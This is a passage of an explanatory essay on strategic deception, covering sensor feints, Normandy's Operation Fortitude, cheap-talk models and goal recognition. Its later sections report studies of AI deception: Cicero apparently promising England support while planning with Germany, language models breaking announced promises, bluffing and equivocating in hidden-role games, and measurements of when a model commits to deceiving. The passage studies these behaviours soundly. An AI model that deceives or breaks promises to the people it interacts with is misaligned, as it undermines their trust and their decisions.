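The table also shows that a naive attacker saves at most 0.015 by using this sensor but loses five times that, 0.075, if the defender always deceives.

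### When deception fails or costs too much

Hespanha calls a sensor trustworthy when χ(2,0) ≥ χ(1,1), meaning that the attacker is at least as likely to detect the hidden pair as the single unit on show. The first sensor fails this test because those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose a better sensor detects a hidden pair with probability 0.8, a single unit on show with probability 0.6 and a single hidden unit with probability 0.5. Even if the defender shows the single unit every time, most of the one-sided detections are at the stronger target. A naive attacker's loss is 0.62, which is lower than it would be without the sensor.

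In this case the defender shows the single unit every time, because hiding it would let the attacker's cost fall further, to 0.605. So an attacker may know that its opponent is always trying to deceive it and still do best by believing the sensor.

Deception can also weaken the defence, because the trick requires a two-one split, which protects the targets poorly if c1 + c2 is less than 1. Suppose c1 is 0.2 and c2 is 0.6. Without a sensor, the defender would put all three units at one target and keep the attacker's cost at 0.5. A two-one split would lower it to 0.4.

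Suppose the attacker again has the first, untrustworthy sensor, which detects three hidden units with probability 0.4 and never detects anything at an empty target. Massing all three units is now dangerous for the defender, because a naive attacker who detects them will strike the empty target. By Hespanha's formulas, the defender now masses its units one time in three and otherwise splits them and deceives. The attacker is naive one time in three and otherwise blind, and its average loss is 0.433.

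Hespanha describes the defender as avoiding deception in this case, but with these numbers it still deceives two-thirds of the time, and doing so weakens its defence. Against this mix, all three kinds of attacker have the same expected loss, so the attacker gains nothing by acting on a detection. That loss is below 0.5 because the possibility of naive play forces the defender to abandon its best layout.

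The more recent *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a contest that runs over many moves. A defender knows which of two assets on a four-by-four grid is real. Each turn, it reinforces one asset while an attacker, who sees every reinforcement, moves towards one of them. The attacker starts out 80 percent sure that asset 1 is real. The defender reinforces asset 0 on the first turn with probability 0.71 if asset 0 is real and 0.16 if asset 1 is real. An attacker who sees asset 0 reinforced therefore raises its estimate that asset 0 is real from 20 to 53 percent. On one path that Pan and colleagues trace, the defender then keeps reinforcing asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the attacker learns nothing more. When it reaches the point where the routes to the two assets split, it has no reason to prefer either one.

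The defender's average score is 19 percent better than it would be if both sides knew which asset was real. Against this defender, an attacker who ignores every reinforcement and goes to the asset more likely to be real does as well as the equilibrium attacker, like Hespanha's blind attacker. The defender could also reinforce only the real asset without losing anything at first, but an attacker who noticed would eliminate the whole gain. Pan and colleagues contrast the defender's strategy with programs that waste resources by maximising an observer's confusion for its own sake.

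### Small feints and large ones

An attacker gives up little by showing a unit that has to be somewhere anyway, but a feint uses up forces that could have joined the main attack. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) ask how much of its force an attacker should commit to a feint.

The attacker sends a share x of its force to location a and the remaining 1 − x to location b. The defender then receives a signal that points to a with probability p(x) and to b otherwise. This probability rises with x and is symmetric between the two locations. If the attacker sends its whole force to one location, the signal always points there. The defender then divides a force the same size as the attacker's between the two locations. In the simplest version, only one location matters, and only the attacker knows which. The attacker's score is its own force there minus the defender's.

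An attacker who always sent everything to the real target would score zero, because the signal would point there and the defender would match it. The attacker's alternative depends on whether the signal is noisier or more revealing than p(x) = x. If the attacker sends 80 percent of the force to *a*, a noisy signal points there less than 80 percent of the time, and a revealing signal does so more than 80 percent of the time.

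When the signal is noisy, the first troops diverted cause the most confusion. In one example, the defender sends everything wherever the signal points, and the chance that the signal is read correctly is p(x) = ½ + 4(x − ½)³, where x is the share of the attacker's force sent to the real target. Diverting 10 percent of the force cuts that chance from 100 to 76 percent. Diverting 21 percent cuts it to 60 percent, and beyond that the attacker loses more in force than it gains in confusion. The attacker therefore always feints with 21 percent of its force, and scores 0.79 − 0.60, or about 0.19. Even knowing this, the defender does best to follow the signal, because it is right about 60 percent of the time.

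A small feint is wasted when the signal is revealing. Suppose the attacker has to divert 60 percent of its force to make sure the signal points the wrong way. If it always did so, the defender would defend the other location, so the attacker varies its plan. Sometimes it sends everything to the real target, and sometimes it uses 60 percent as a diversion and makes the real attack with 40. Let y be the share of the defender's force that goes where the signal points. The all-out attack scores 1 − y and the sneak attack scores 0.4 − (1 − y). The two are equal when y is 0.8, where both score 0.2. Hendricks and McAfee compare this to a play in American football in which the whole line runs one way and the quarterback, hiding the ball behind his leg, jogs off alone the other way.

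If the signal becomes even more revealing, the attacker can reverse it by diverting just over half the force. That leaves nearly half for the real attack, and the attacker's score rises to 0.25.

| Signal | What the attacker does | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost useless | Always feints with a token force | 0.50 |
| Noisy, as in the curve above | Always feints with 21 percent | 0.19 |
| On the line p(x) = x | Can do equally well in many ways | 0 |
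| Revealing, 60 percent needed to reverse it | Sometimes feints, with 60 percent | 0.20 |
| Almost perfect | Sometimes feints, with just over half | 0.25 |

In this model, a defender who improves its sensor beyond the dividing line makes its own position worse. This result depends on the sensor comparing the sizes of two forces, when the defender needs to know which one the attacker is counting on. A more accurate troop count makes a large diversion more convincing, whereas a sensor that detected the attacker's purpose would not have this drawback. The result also assumes that the attacker knows how good the sensor is.

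Caution doesn't always help the defender. If the signal is noisy, a defender who dislikes risk splits its force more evenly. The attacker responds by sending more of its force to the real target, and scores higher. If the signal is revealing, the defender's attitude to risk doesn't affect the attacker's score.

### Normandy

Hendricks and McAfee's main example is the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. Calais was the natural place to land because it offered the shortest supply lines and good roads inland, and the Germans could see that. The Allies chose Normandy and mounted Operation Fortitude to keep German attention on Calais.

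Before the Normandy landings, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and put General George Patton in command. It had inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover, rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary and steady coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept. Real troops held manoeuvres nearby, and the Allies fed false information to known German agents. Hendricks and McAfee's slides for *Feints* also list dummy paratroopers that smoked and played recorded gunfire, boats that jammed radar, and aircraft that dropped aluminium foil to blind it. Even after the landings began, the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German high command thought Normandy was the diversion, and nineteen divisions waited at Calais for an attack the Allies never made.

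Hendricks and McAfee class Normandy as a noisy case, and it partly fits, because the Allies put most of their invasion force into the real attack and relatively little into the feint. But they directed two thirds of their bombing at the false target, as in a revealing case, so the feint was small only when measured by troops.

The German response is also hard to reconcile with a noisy signal, which should lead a defender to split its forces roughly evenly and lean only slightly towards the location indicated. Nineteen divisions at Calais would fit that if there were nearly as many in Normandy, but the Germans kept them at Calais for days after a huge and visible landing in Normandy. Treating the larger visible force as a possible diversion is what a defender should do when signals are revealing. However, Hendricks and McAfee's model has only one signal and one response, so it leaves out the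 critical days after the landing. A single invasion also can't confirm a theory about how often attackers should feint.

### Crawford's objections

The economist Vincent Crawford raised three objections, working from an earlier version of the model, in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001).

Crawford's first objection is that the faking took few resources. In the model, a feint works because it uses up real force. Rubber tanks and radio traffic took very little compared with an invasion, so he thinks they were closer to talk than to a large movement of troops. If a signal takes nothing to send and the two sides' interests are directly opposed, a rational receiver ignores it, so the Germans should have ignored Patton's army. The objection is strong for the tanks and radio traffic but weaker for the bombing, which used aircraft and crews that the Allies needed in Normandy.

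Crawford also points out that an unopposed landing at Calais would have been worth more to the Allies than one in Normandy. He asks why, if they expected the deception to succeed, they didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais. In *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), he calls this a puzzle that game theory should resolve, though he admits that the history was much more complex. Hendricks and McAfee report that allowing for differences between the sites in an earlier version did not qualitatively change how the players behave. That doesn't answer Crawford, because in their solution the attacker picks its target at random, and he wants an explanation of why the Allies chose Normandy.

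The last objection is that the equilibrium requires each side to know what the other believes and that it is rational, and to strike a delicate balance of probabilities that depends on the details of the signal. Players might settle into this over many rounds, but D-Day happened only once. Of the three objections, this is the most damaging to using the model's numbers, because neither side could have known p(x). The reasoning about small and large feints is less affected, since it depends only on whether a small diversion does much to confuse the enemy.

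In Crawford's model, not everyone is fully rational, and some receivers simply believe what they hear. Another possible explanation for the deception's success is that the Germans already expected the Allies to land at Calais, and the deception confirmed this belief. Hespanha adds that the many diversions overloaded the Germans' limited attention.

### Scouting, changing plans and decoys

The defenders in these models act once on what they see, but real commanders can look, change their minds and look again. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) adds this option to a simple game. Each player prepares one of two actions, and one player wins if the actions match while the other wins if they differ. Each then gets a scouting report on the other's preparations. If either wants to change plans, both start again, and they fight only when both are willing.

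Suppose player 1's scouts are right three times in four and player 2's are right two times in three. A battle takes place only when both players' scouts predict victory for their own side, so one side's scouts must be wrong. The probability that player 1's scouts are right and player 2's are wrong is 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/4. The probability of the reverse is 1/4 × 2/3, or 1/6. Player 1 therefore wins three battles in five.

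A naive player 1 would expect to win 75 percent of battles, since that is how often the scouts are right, but wins 60 percent. A naive player 2 would expect to win 67 percent but wins 40 percent. Both overestimate their chances because they forget that the opponent also has scouts and avoids battles it expects to lose.

If player 1 can force a battle at any time, which Kuhle calls having the initiative, player 2 can no longer back out, and player 1 wins 75 percent of the time. A player who can both force battles and escape from them, as Kuhle suggests the Huns often could, would win 86 percent of the time with these scouts.

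Player 2 can respond with decoys. Suppose player 1's true report is right 75 percent of the time, but a decoy replaces it half the time without player 1 knowing when. If the decoys always pointed to the wrong action, the reports player 1 received would be right only 37.5 percent of the time. Player 1 could then do the opposite of what they indicated, if they realised this. Player 2 therefore makes a quarter of the decoys truthful, so that the reports are right exactly half the time and give player 1 no information. If decoys replaced the true report less than a third of the time, player 2 would make them all false, because the reports would still be right more often than not.

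A deceiver can at best make an alert opponent's information useless, as in Hespanha's game. An opponent who doesn't suspect decoys can end up worse off than with no scouts, and one who has the initiative and uses it confidently is the most exposed.

Kuhle concludes that decoys help most against an opponent with the initiative, but that isn't true for every pair of scouts. With the figures above, decoys cut player 1's chance of winning by 25 percentage points if player 1 has the initiative (from 75% to 50%) and by nearly 27 if it doesn't (from 60% to 33%).

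Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, has since rewritten the model completely. The new version leaves out decoys and has two hunters who would both do best by hunting a stag together but may settle for rabbits. Good scouting leads them to the stag as long as either can call off the hunt after seeing the other arrive with rabbit nets. If either can force the hunt to go ahead without losing anything by it, settling for rabbits can become stable again, however good the scouting is.

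### What to measure before relying on a sensor

Hespanha's first sensor would have passed an ordinary accuracy trial, because it detects the stronger side more often when nobody is faking. A designer needs to test it against deliberate fakes, comparing how often it detects the real thing when an opponent has hidden it as well as possible with how often it detects the fake when the opponent has made it as conspicuous as possible. By the usual approximation, about 15 trials of each kind are enough to distinguish rates of 0.3 and 0.8 four times out of five. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.6 that reliably takes nearly 400 of each.

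If the sensor fails that comparison, the designer can work out how often an opponent would have to fake the signal to make it worthless. A break-even rate of one in six leaves little room for error when the signal is easy to fake. The designer should also compare what the sensor saves when the signal is genuine with what it loses when the opponent always fakes it. For Hespanha's first sensor, these were 0.015 and 0.075.

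How hard a signal is to fake has to be measured as the share of the opponent's real effort that a convincing fake uses up. A single figure isn't enough, because Hendricks and McAfee's results depend on how the sensor's accuracy changes as that share grows. In an exercise, a designer could have a mock attacker divert 10, 25 and 50 percent of its force and record how often the sensor still identifies the larger part. If diverting 10 percent already causes many errors, small feints are likely to be routine. If errors appear only near 50 percent, the danger is a diversion larger than the real attack.

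Finally, a designer should check whether the user can still refuse to act when the reading arrives, and keep separate records for cases where the opponent chose to go ahead. In Kuhle's first example, Player 1's scouts are right in 75 percent of all their reports, but in only 60 percent of those that lead to a battle.

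## Whether to believe what an opponent says

An announcement uses no resources, whereas a feint uses troops and even a rubber tank has to be built. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it uses no resources and does not commit the sender to anything. Threats, promises and denials are often cheap talk.

### Why a free message should carry no information

In the zero-sum game behind Crawford's theory of lying, an attacker strikes either Calais or Normandy, and a defender guards one of the two. The attacker gets 0 for striking the guarded target, 1 for striking an unguarded Normandy, and *a* for striking an unguarded Calais. Crawford makes *a* greater than 1 because Calais was the easier place to land, and uses 1.4 in his example.

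Suppose first that the two sides cannot communicate. As in the game of the two valleys, the attacker does best to make the defender's two choices equally bad. It therefore strikes Calais with probability *p*, where 1.4*p* = 1 − *p*. This gives *p* = 5/12, or about 42 percent. The attacker then gets 7/12, or about 0.58, on average, whatever the defender does.

Suppose the attacker now names a target before both sides move, and strikes Calais 60 percent of the time after announcing "Calais". A defender who knew this would guard Calais after that announcement, and the attacker would earn only 0.4, compared with the 0.58 it could earn by striking Calais 42 percent of the time whatever it announced. The attacker does no better if "Calais" usually means Normandy, because the defender would then guard Normandy. In equilibrium, the chance of an attack on Calais is therefore 42 percent after every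 announcement, and the defender learns nothing from the announcement.

The attacker deceives nobody in this equilibrium, because the defender doesn't believe anything the attacker says. Yet people do believe lies told by real opponents. The argument depends on the assumptions that the two sides' interests are directly opposed, that both know this, and that each correctly works out the other's strategy. Lies can succeed when any of these assumptions fails.

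### Crawford's liars and believers

Crawford drops the assumption that everybody works out the other side's strategy. Most of his players reason a fixed number of steps and stop.

| Steps | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Tells the truth | Believes the announcement |
| **1** | Lies, to fool a defender who believes | Assumes the opposite, to catch an attacker who lies |
| **2** | Tells the truth, to fool a defender who assumes the opposite | Believes, to catch an attacker who tells the truth |

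The pattern repeats at higher steps, so each of these attackers is either a truth-teller or a liar, and each defender is either a believer or an inverter. The simple attackers all strike Calais, the more valuable target, and differ only in what they announce.

A fifth type, the sophisticated player, knows how common each type is and chooses a best response to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players. Players cannot see which type an opponent is.

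In Crawford's example, there are three liars for every truth-teller and three believers for every inverter. Suppose that 20 percent of attackers are sophisticated, 60 percent are liars and 20 percent are truth-tellers, and that 40 percent of defenders are sophisticated, 45 percent are believers and 15 percent are inverters. In equilibrium, sophisticated attackers announce Calais and strike Normandy, while sophisticated defenders guard Calais whatever the attacker announces.

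| Announces | Strikes | Defenders in the wrong place | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calais** | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.85 |
| **Normandy** | Calais | Believers | 0.63 |
| **Normandy** | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.55 |
| **Calais** | Calais | Inverters | 0.21 |

A sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" knows that the speaker is a liar and will strike Calais. "Calais" is equally likely to come from a truth-teller, who will strike there, or a sophisticated attacker, who will strike Normandy. The defender does better to guard Calais, because a wrong guess there loses 1 instead of 1.4. It can predict what a sophisticated attacker will do but still loses to it, because it can't tell that attacker from a truth-teller. Even so, sophisticated defenders lose only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.28 for inverters and 1.04 for believers.

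Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy is an equilibrium as long as the shares of believers and sophisticated attackers both stay below certain limits. If there are too many believers, a sophisticated attacker does better to announce Normandy and attack Calais, since each believer it fools there is worth 1.4. With three believers per inverter, this happens when believers make up 58 percent of defenders. If there are too many sophisticated attackers, "Calais" becomes such a strong sign of an attack on Normandy that sophisticated defenders should stop guarding Calais when they hear it. With three liars per truth-teller, this happens when sophisticated attackers exceed 26 percent of all attackers. Crawford uses this equilibrium to explain why the Allies did not do the reverse.

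The advantage disappears when sophisticated players are common on both sides. Suppose they make up 60 percent of each side, with the other types in the same ratios as before. If sophisticated attackers always struck Normandy after announcing Calais, defenders would come to expect it. These attackers therefore vary both their announcements and their targets until the chance of an attack on Calais, counting the simple attackers too, is 42 percent after either announcement. A believer then loses 0.58 on average, the same as everybody else. Crawford writes that the rational players' strategies protect all players from exploitation.

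He suggests that sophistication would spread only until it no longer gave an advantage, so some believers could survive in the long run. He calls his limits plausible, but he chose the proportions for illustration, and they are hard to estimate for real generals. A defender can use one of his results without knowing the exact proportions. Whenever sophisticated players have a single best plan and don't need to randomise, the sophisticated defender ignores the announcement and guards the place where a mistake would do the most damage.

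### A reputation built to be spent

Crawford's players meet only once, but he also points to a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a sender and receiver deal with each other repeatedly, and the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while, so that the receiver takes it for a friend, and then exploit that trust by lying.

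Bayes' rule shows how much to trust a sender who has told the truth so far. Suppose a friend always tells the truth, and the receiver starts with even odds that the sender is a friend. If an enemy would lie half the time, each true report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so five true reports raise the odds to 32 to 1. But if an enemy would tell the truth about every small matter while waiting to lie about a big one, each true report about a small matter has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even fifty of them leave the odds unchanged. A true report is therefore useful evidence only if an enemy would have lost something by being honest.

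### Why a strong side may feign weakness

In the autumn of 1950 the American government had to decide whether to carry the Korean War into North Korea. China threatened to intervene but made no obvious preparations, and the Americans concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea, with orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. Their counter-attack broke the American-led offensive.

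Slantchev (2009) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that the Americans were following the usual theory of bargaining. According to this theory, a strong side that wants concessions should do something so expensive or risky that a weak side wouldn't copy it. If it doesn't, it is probably weak. China apparently wanted to deter the Americans, so it had good reason to show its troops.

Slantchev's model adds a reason to hide strength. One player, who is secretly strong or weak, demands a share of a prize. The other can accept or fight, and she can buy extra arms before fighting. Suppose a weak demander would win a war 40 percent of the time and a strong one 80 percent, and her extra arms would cut these figures to 30 and 50 percent. If arming costs a fifth of the prize, it is worthwhile against a strong opponent but not a weak one. She should therefore arm if she thinks he is more likely to be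 strong than weak.

A strong demander who reveals his strength can ask for a better deal, but if his opponent refuses, she will have armed by the time they fight. In what Slantchev calls feint equilibria, a weak demander always makes a modest demand and a strong one sometimes copies it. The strong demander then gets a worse deal if she agrees, but has the advantage of surprise if she refuses. A player in Kuhn poker who passes with the highest card makes a similar trade.

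The model shows that Chinese secrecy could have been rational, but not that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. Other accounts, which Slantchev rejects, hold that the threats were credible and the Americans misjudged them, or that China wanted the war. The model also affects how much a detector should infer from an opponent's silence. If weak sides never mobilise openly and strong sides do so half the time, seeing no mobilisation only halves the odds that the opponent is strong.

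### Did Cicero deceive?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Nobody enforces promises. Two players can gain together at a third player's expense, so messages can be informative, but the game usually has only one winner.

Meta's program Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy against people in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games it scored more than double the human average. It tied its messages to its moves as follows:

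1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planning algorithm chose Cicero's own orders in the light of those predictions.
3. Cicero's planned orders, together with those it expected from the player it was talking to, formed an "intent".
4. A language model, which Meta had fine-tuned on human games, wrote a message to fit the intent.
5. Cicero updated its plan after each message it sent or received, and the final plan became its orders.

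Meta's researchers described Cicero's dialogue as largely honest and helpful. One of them, Mike Lewis, explained apparent betrayals as changes of mind. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in their survey *AI Deception* after reading the game transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend them there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany they could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England.

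Under Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, whether Cicero deceived England depends partly on its intent when it wrote the message. If that intent included defending England, the message was true when Cicero sent it, even if the intent changed soon afterwards. If not, the promise was false from the start. The order of the messages supports Park and colleagues, but Cicero's stored intents would be better evidence than the transcript. Cicero also told Germany that England thought it had French support. This reads like a confession, though a language model trained on human games might write it because human players often do.

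Even if the innocent explanation is correct, Cicero's promise was a poor guide for England because it held only until Cicero next updated its plan. Meta's researchers also wrote that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game, so it did not consider its long-term reputation when it planned.

Counting how often an opponent's promises match their orders avoids the question of intent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) did this for several language models, using eight games per model. One judge model picked out the promises, and another compared them with the next set of orders. The players broke promises of support or joint attacks most often.

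### How often language models lie

Published lying rates for language models vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games about group dilemmas such as sharing a fishery. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would really do. The models departed from their announcements 56.6 percent of the time on average, with individual rates from 29 to 68 percent. They took 73 percent of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38 percent of those to gain at the group's expense.

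Calling all of this lying would overstate it. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to mislead anybody, and the prompt told the models to maximise their own outcome. Another model scored the explanations for more than 20,000 broken promises and rated most as showing little or no awareness of breaking one.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies twenty copies of GPT-5 mini that built up industry and armies, raided their neighbours, and could declare whom they would attack next. The models chose what to declare, and some declarations were false even when the prompt did not mention lying. False declarations became more common when the prompt permitted lying, mainly through bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing.

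Bhandary and colleagues count a declaration as false if the model's next action doesn't match it. But the situation may have changed in between and given the model an honest reason to change its plan, which is also a weakness in the case against Cicero. A false declaration also doesn't show that any neighbour believed it.

In hidden-role games, a few players secretly work against the rest and have to talk their way out of suspicion. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, in which "impostors" kill crewmates and then join the discussion about who did it. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2. A second model classified 91.2 percent of their deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or non-committal talk, and only 2.2 percent as outright falsehood. No type of deception was reliably linked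 to winning.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain lies more than vagueness. But they also report these categories for the crewmates, who have no murders to hide, so some of the equivocation is probably ordinary vagueness. Their results come from one model, released in 2024, and may not hold for newer ones.

Asking speakers whether they were deceptive doesn't reliably identify deception either. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), models playing the hidden-role game Werewolf privately labelled each of their own statements as honest or deceptive. In the detailed results, werewolves labelled 76 percent of their statements deceptive, but ordinary villagers labelled 71 percent of theirs the same way, often because they had been cautious or left something out. The abstract gives a figure of 31 percent of turns for werewolves and reports far more statements.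 This discrepancy is unexplained, so neither rate is a safe estimate.

### An intended bluff or a mistake

A poker player who bets a weak hand may be bluffing or may have misjudged the cards, and the bet looks the same either way. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to tell bluffs from mistakes by reading the players' reasoning. Seven language models played 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em and wrote down their reasons for each action. The researchers picked out bets and raises made after the first betting round by players with less than a 35 percent chance of winning, then asked another model whether the written reasons showed that the player knew its hand was weak.

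In their worked example, Grok 4 made six such bets. The judge rated all six as intentional, and the opponents folded to four of them. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate of only about 60 percent, and Singla and colleagues want at least 20 bluffs before they treat a score as reliable. The six bets were 5.5 percent of Grok's bets and raises after the first round. In the simple two-player model of a final bet, a quarter to a third of bets would be bluffs at ordinary bet sizes, but the comparison is loose because up to seven models shared a table.

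Bluffing also requires more than knowing that a hand is weak, because a bluffer bets to make others fold. Researchers could test for this aim by replaying the hand and telling the model that its opponent will call any bet. A model that had been bluffing should then stop betting.

A model's written reasons are an uncertain guide to how it plays. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that models sometimes acted against the reasoning they had just given. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a model can explain one hand plausibly and still bluff too often or too rarely overall. In a pilot experiment, training a model on posts from a poker forum taught it the vocabulary and some rules of thumb, but not how to balance bluffs against strong hands.

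In *Skill Issue* (2026), one small model playing Kuhn poker bet the highest card at least 92 percent of the time but almost never bluffed with the lowest. At equilibrium, a player who bets the highest card this frequently also bluffs with the lowest about 30 percent of the time. An opponent who noticed the model's pattern could fold the middle card whenever it bet and lose almost nothing.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the moment when a model decides to deceive. One of their five settings is the card game Bluff, in which a player puts cards face down and announces their rank, so a program can check every claim against the cards. They took a deceptive answer from a model that reasons in writing, cut the reasoning off after one sentence, and had the model continue from there 50 times. They used the share of deceptive endings to measure how committed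 the model was to deceiving by that point, and repeated this at other sentences to find where the share jumped.

Across four models, between 16 and 58 percent of deceptive answers contained a jump of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next. On average, the jump came about three fifths of the way through the answer. When human readers read up to the sentence before the jump, most of them predicted deception in 26 percent of cases. When they also read the next sentence, this rose to 79 percent.

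A sudden jump at a sentence that states a plan is better evidence of a decision than a false claim alone. But in three of the four models, most deceptive answers had no such jump. Some of the labels could also count honest mistakes as deception. When a guide directs somebody through a maze, for example, any step off the shortest path is labeled deceptive, even if the guide misread the map. The data also do not show how often models lie by choice, because Merrill and Srivastava kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. Their method requires the model's full reasoning and permission to rerun it many times, which a real opponent would not grant.

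*DecepEval* (2026) needs only the model's behaviour. It presents each of 1,532 tasks in a neutral version and in a version that adds a reason to deceive, such as pressure or a reward. A model that is not good enough at a task should fail about equally often in both, so a higher rate of false reports in the second version suggests deception. The added reasons raised the rate across all nine models, including those that rarely deceived without them. Pressure could raise the rate by making models more careless, so the benchmark also checks their behaviour against stated facts about each task.

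### Language models as lie detectors

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, another hidden-role game, and name the two secret mafia members. It found at least one of them in 52 percent of transcripts from games between copies of GPT-4o and in 59 percent of transcripts from games between people. Random guessing would have succeeded about 38 and 40 percent of the time, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive more effectively than humans.

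The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The comparison used 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. Several transcripts also came from the same game, cut off on different days, which weakens the comparison further. The model and human games were very different too, because the models wrote about 110 words per message and the people wrote about six.

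*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. After seeing a few labelled examples, five judge models each read 480 single statements, half from ordinary wolves and half from ordinary villagers. They identified the speaker's side correctly 60.8 to 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were detecting roles rather than lies, because wolves can tell the truth and villagers can be mistaken. Nobody checked whether any statement was false.

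Even the best judge, with 70 percent accuracy, would be wrong in nearly half of its accusations if it were equally accurate for wolves and villagers. Four of the twelve players in each game are wolves, so the odds that any one player is a wolf start at 1 to 2. An accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which raises the probability that the speaker is a wolf from 33 to 54 percent. Several statements from the same player would help, but less than independent evidence would, because a player's style carries over from one statement to the next.

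In Agarwal and colleagues' Werewolf games, players judged each other's individual statements with 52 percent accuracy. The speakers themselves supplied the truth labels, so the low figure may partly reflect bad labels. Better training data might improve detectors. *AVCORP* (2026) pairs statements labelled by deceptive tactic with written reasoning about what the players believe and want others to believe.

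Cui and colleagues also looked for verbal signs that distinguish wolves from villagers. Wolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty, so a detector that measured only uncertainty would miss the increase in certainty. They also used more emotionally intense language, but nearly all of that difference came from a single word, *tai*, meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words, so a wolf that learned about this sign could remove it by avoiding the word.

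## How to infer an opponent's goal from its moves

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from the actions seen so far. An opponent's moves are harder to fake than its statements about its target, because it has to travel to the real target and every step in the wrong direction takes time.

Early programs compared an agent's actions with a library of plans that somebody had to write in advance. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* replaced the library with an ordinary planning program, which works out the most efficient way to reach a goal. If an agent's moves so far would be wasted effort for a goal, the agent is probably not pursuing that goal.

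### From wasted steps to probabilities

In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, find the cost of the best route from the start.
3. For each goal, find the cost of the cheapest route that includes the moves already seen. The difference between the two costs is the extra cost.
4. Multiply each goal's prior probability by e^(−extra cost), then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

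Suppose a walker starts at (0,0) on a grid and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The possible goals are A at (−3,6) and B at (3,6), each nine steps away, and the observer considers them equally likely. The walker can go straight up for the first six steps and still reach either goal in nine steps total, so the probability of each goal stays at one half during those six steps.

At (0,6) the walker has to turn. If it turns towards B, the probabilities change quickly.

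| Position | Total steps if the goal is A | Total steps if the goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0,6)** | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| **(1,6)** | 11 | 9 | 0.12 |
| **(2,6)** | 13 | 9 | 0.02 |
| **(3,6)** | 15 | 9 | 0.002 |

At (1,6), A has an extra cost of 2, so its weight is e^(−2), or 0.135, against 1 for B. Dividing A's weight by the total of 1.135 gives A a probability of 0.12.

The exponential is an assumption about how agents behave. Under it, each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Multiplying the number of extra steps by a constant, called the rate, strengthens or weakens this effect. With a rate of 0.5, the probability of A at (1,6) would be 0.27.

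Ramírez and Geffner's original formula compares the shortest route that includes the observed moves with the shortest route that does not. It favours goals that leave the agent little choice of route, because the observed moves are more likely under those goals. In the grid example, it gives A a probability of 0.19 at (1,6) instead of 0.12, since a walker heading for B could have taken many other nine-step routes. The simpler version is easier to compute because the steps already taken are the same for every goal and cancel out, so the observer needs only the start and the current position.

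Ramírez and Geffner tested their formula on six kinds of planning problem, all with agents that weren't trying to mislead anyone. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. After seeing half of the agent's actions, the program always ranked the right word first or tied for first, with an average of 2.2 words in the tie. This took about 24 minutes per problem. A cruder planner took under a minute but put the right word at the top only 54 percent of the time.

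### Routes that hide the destination

An agent that can calculate what an observer will infer from its route can also choose a route that misleads the observer. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina) gives the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin. The convoy can keep several destinations plausible or head for a false one.

In the grid example, a walker bound for A can keep its goal ambiguous by going straight up and then left. It can also walk to B first and then across to A, which takes 15 steps instead of 9. The formula then favours B for the first 11 steps, including two after the walker has left B. A human observer would do better, because passing through B without stopping shows that B is not the goal.

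Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive whenever the real goal is not the single most likely one. This is broader than Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires a false belief.

They call the final such step on a route the last deceptive point. After it, the real goal stays the most likely until the agent arrives. Both routes to A have the same last deceptive point, (0,6), because no route can remain deceptive within a certain distance of the real goal. For one false goal, that distance is half of

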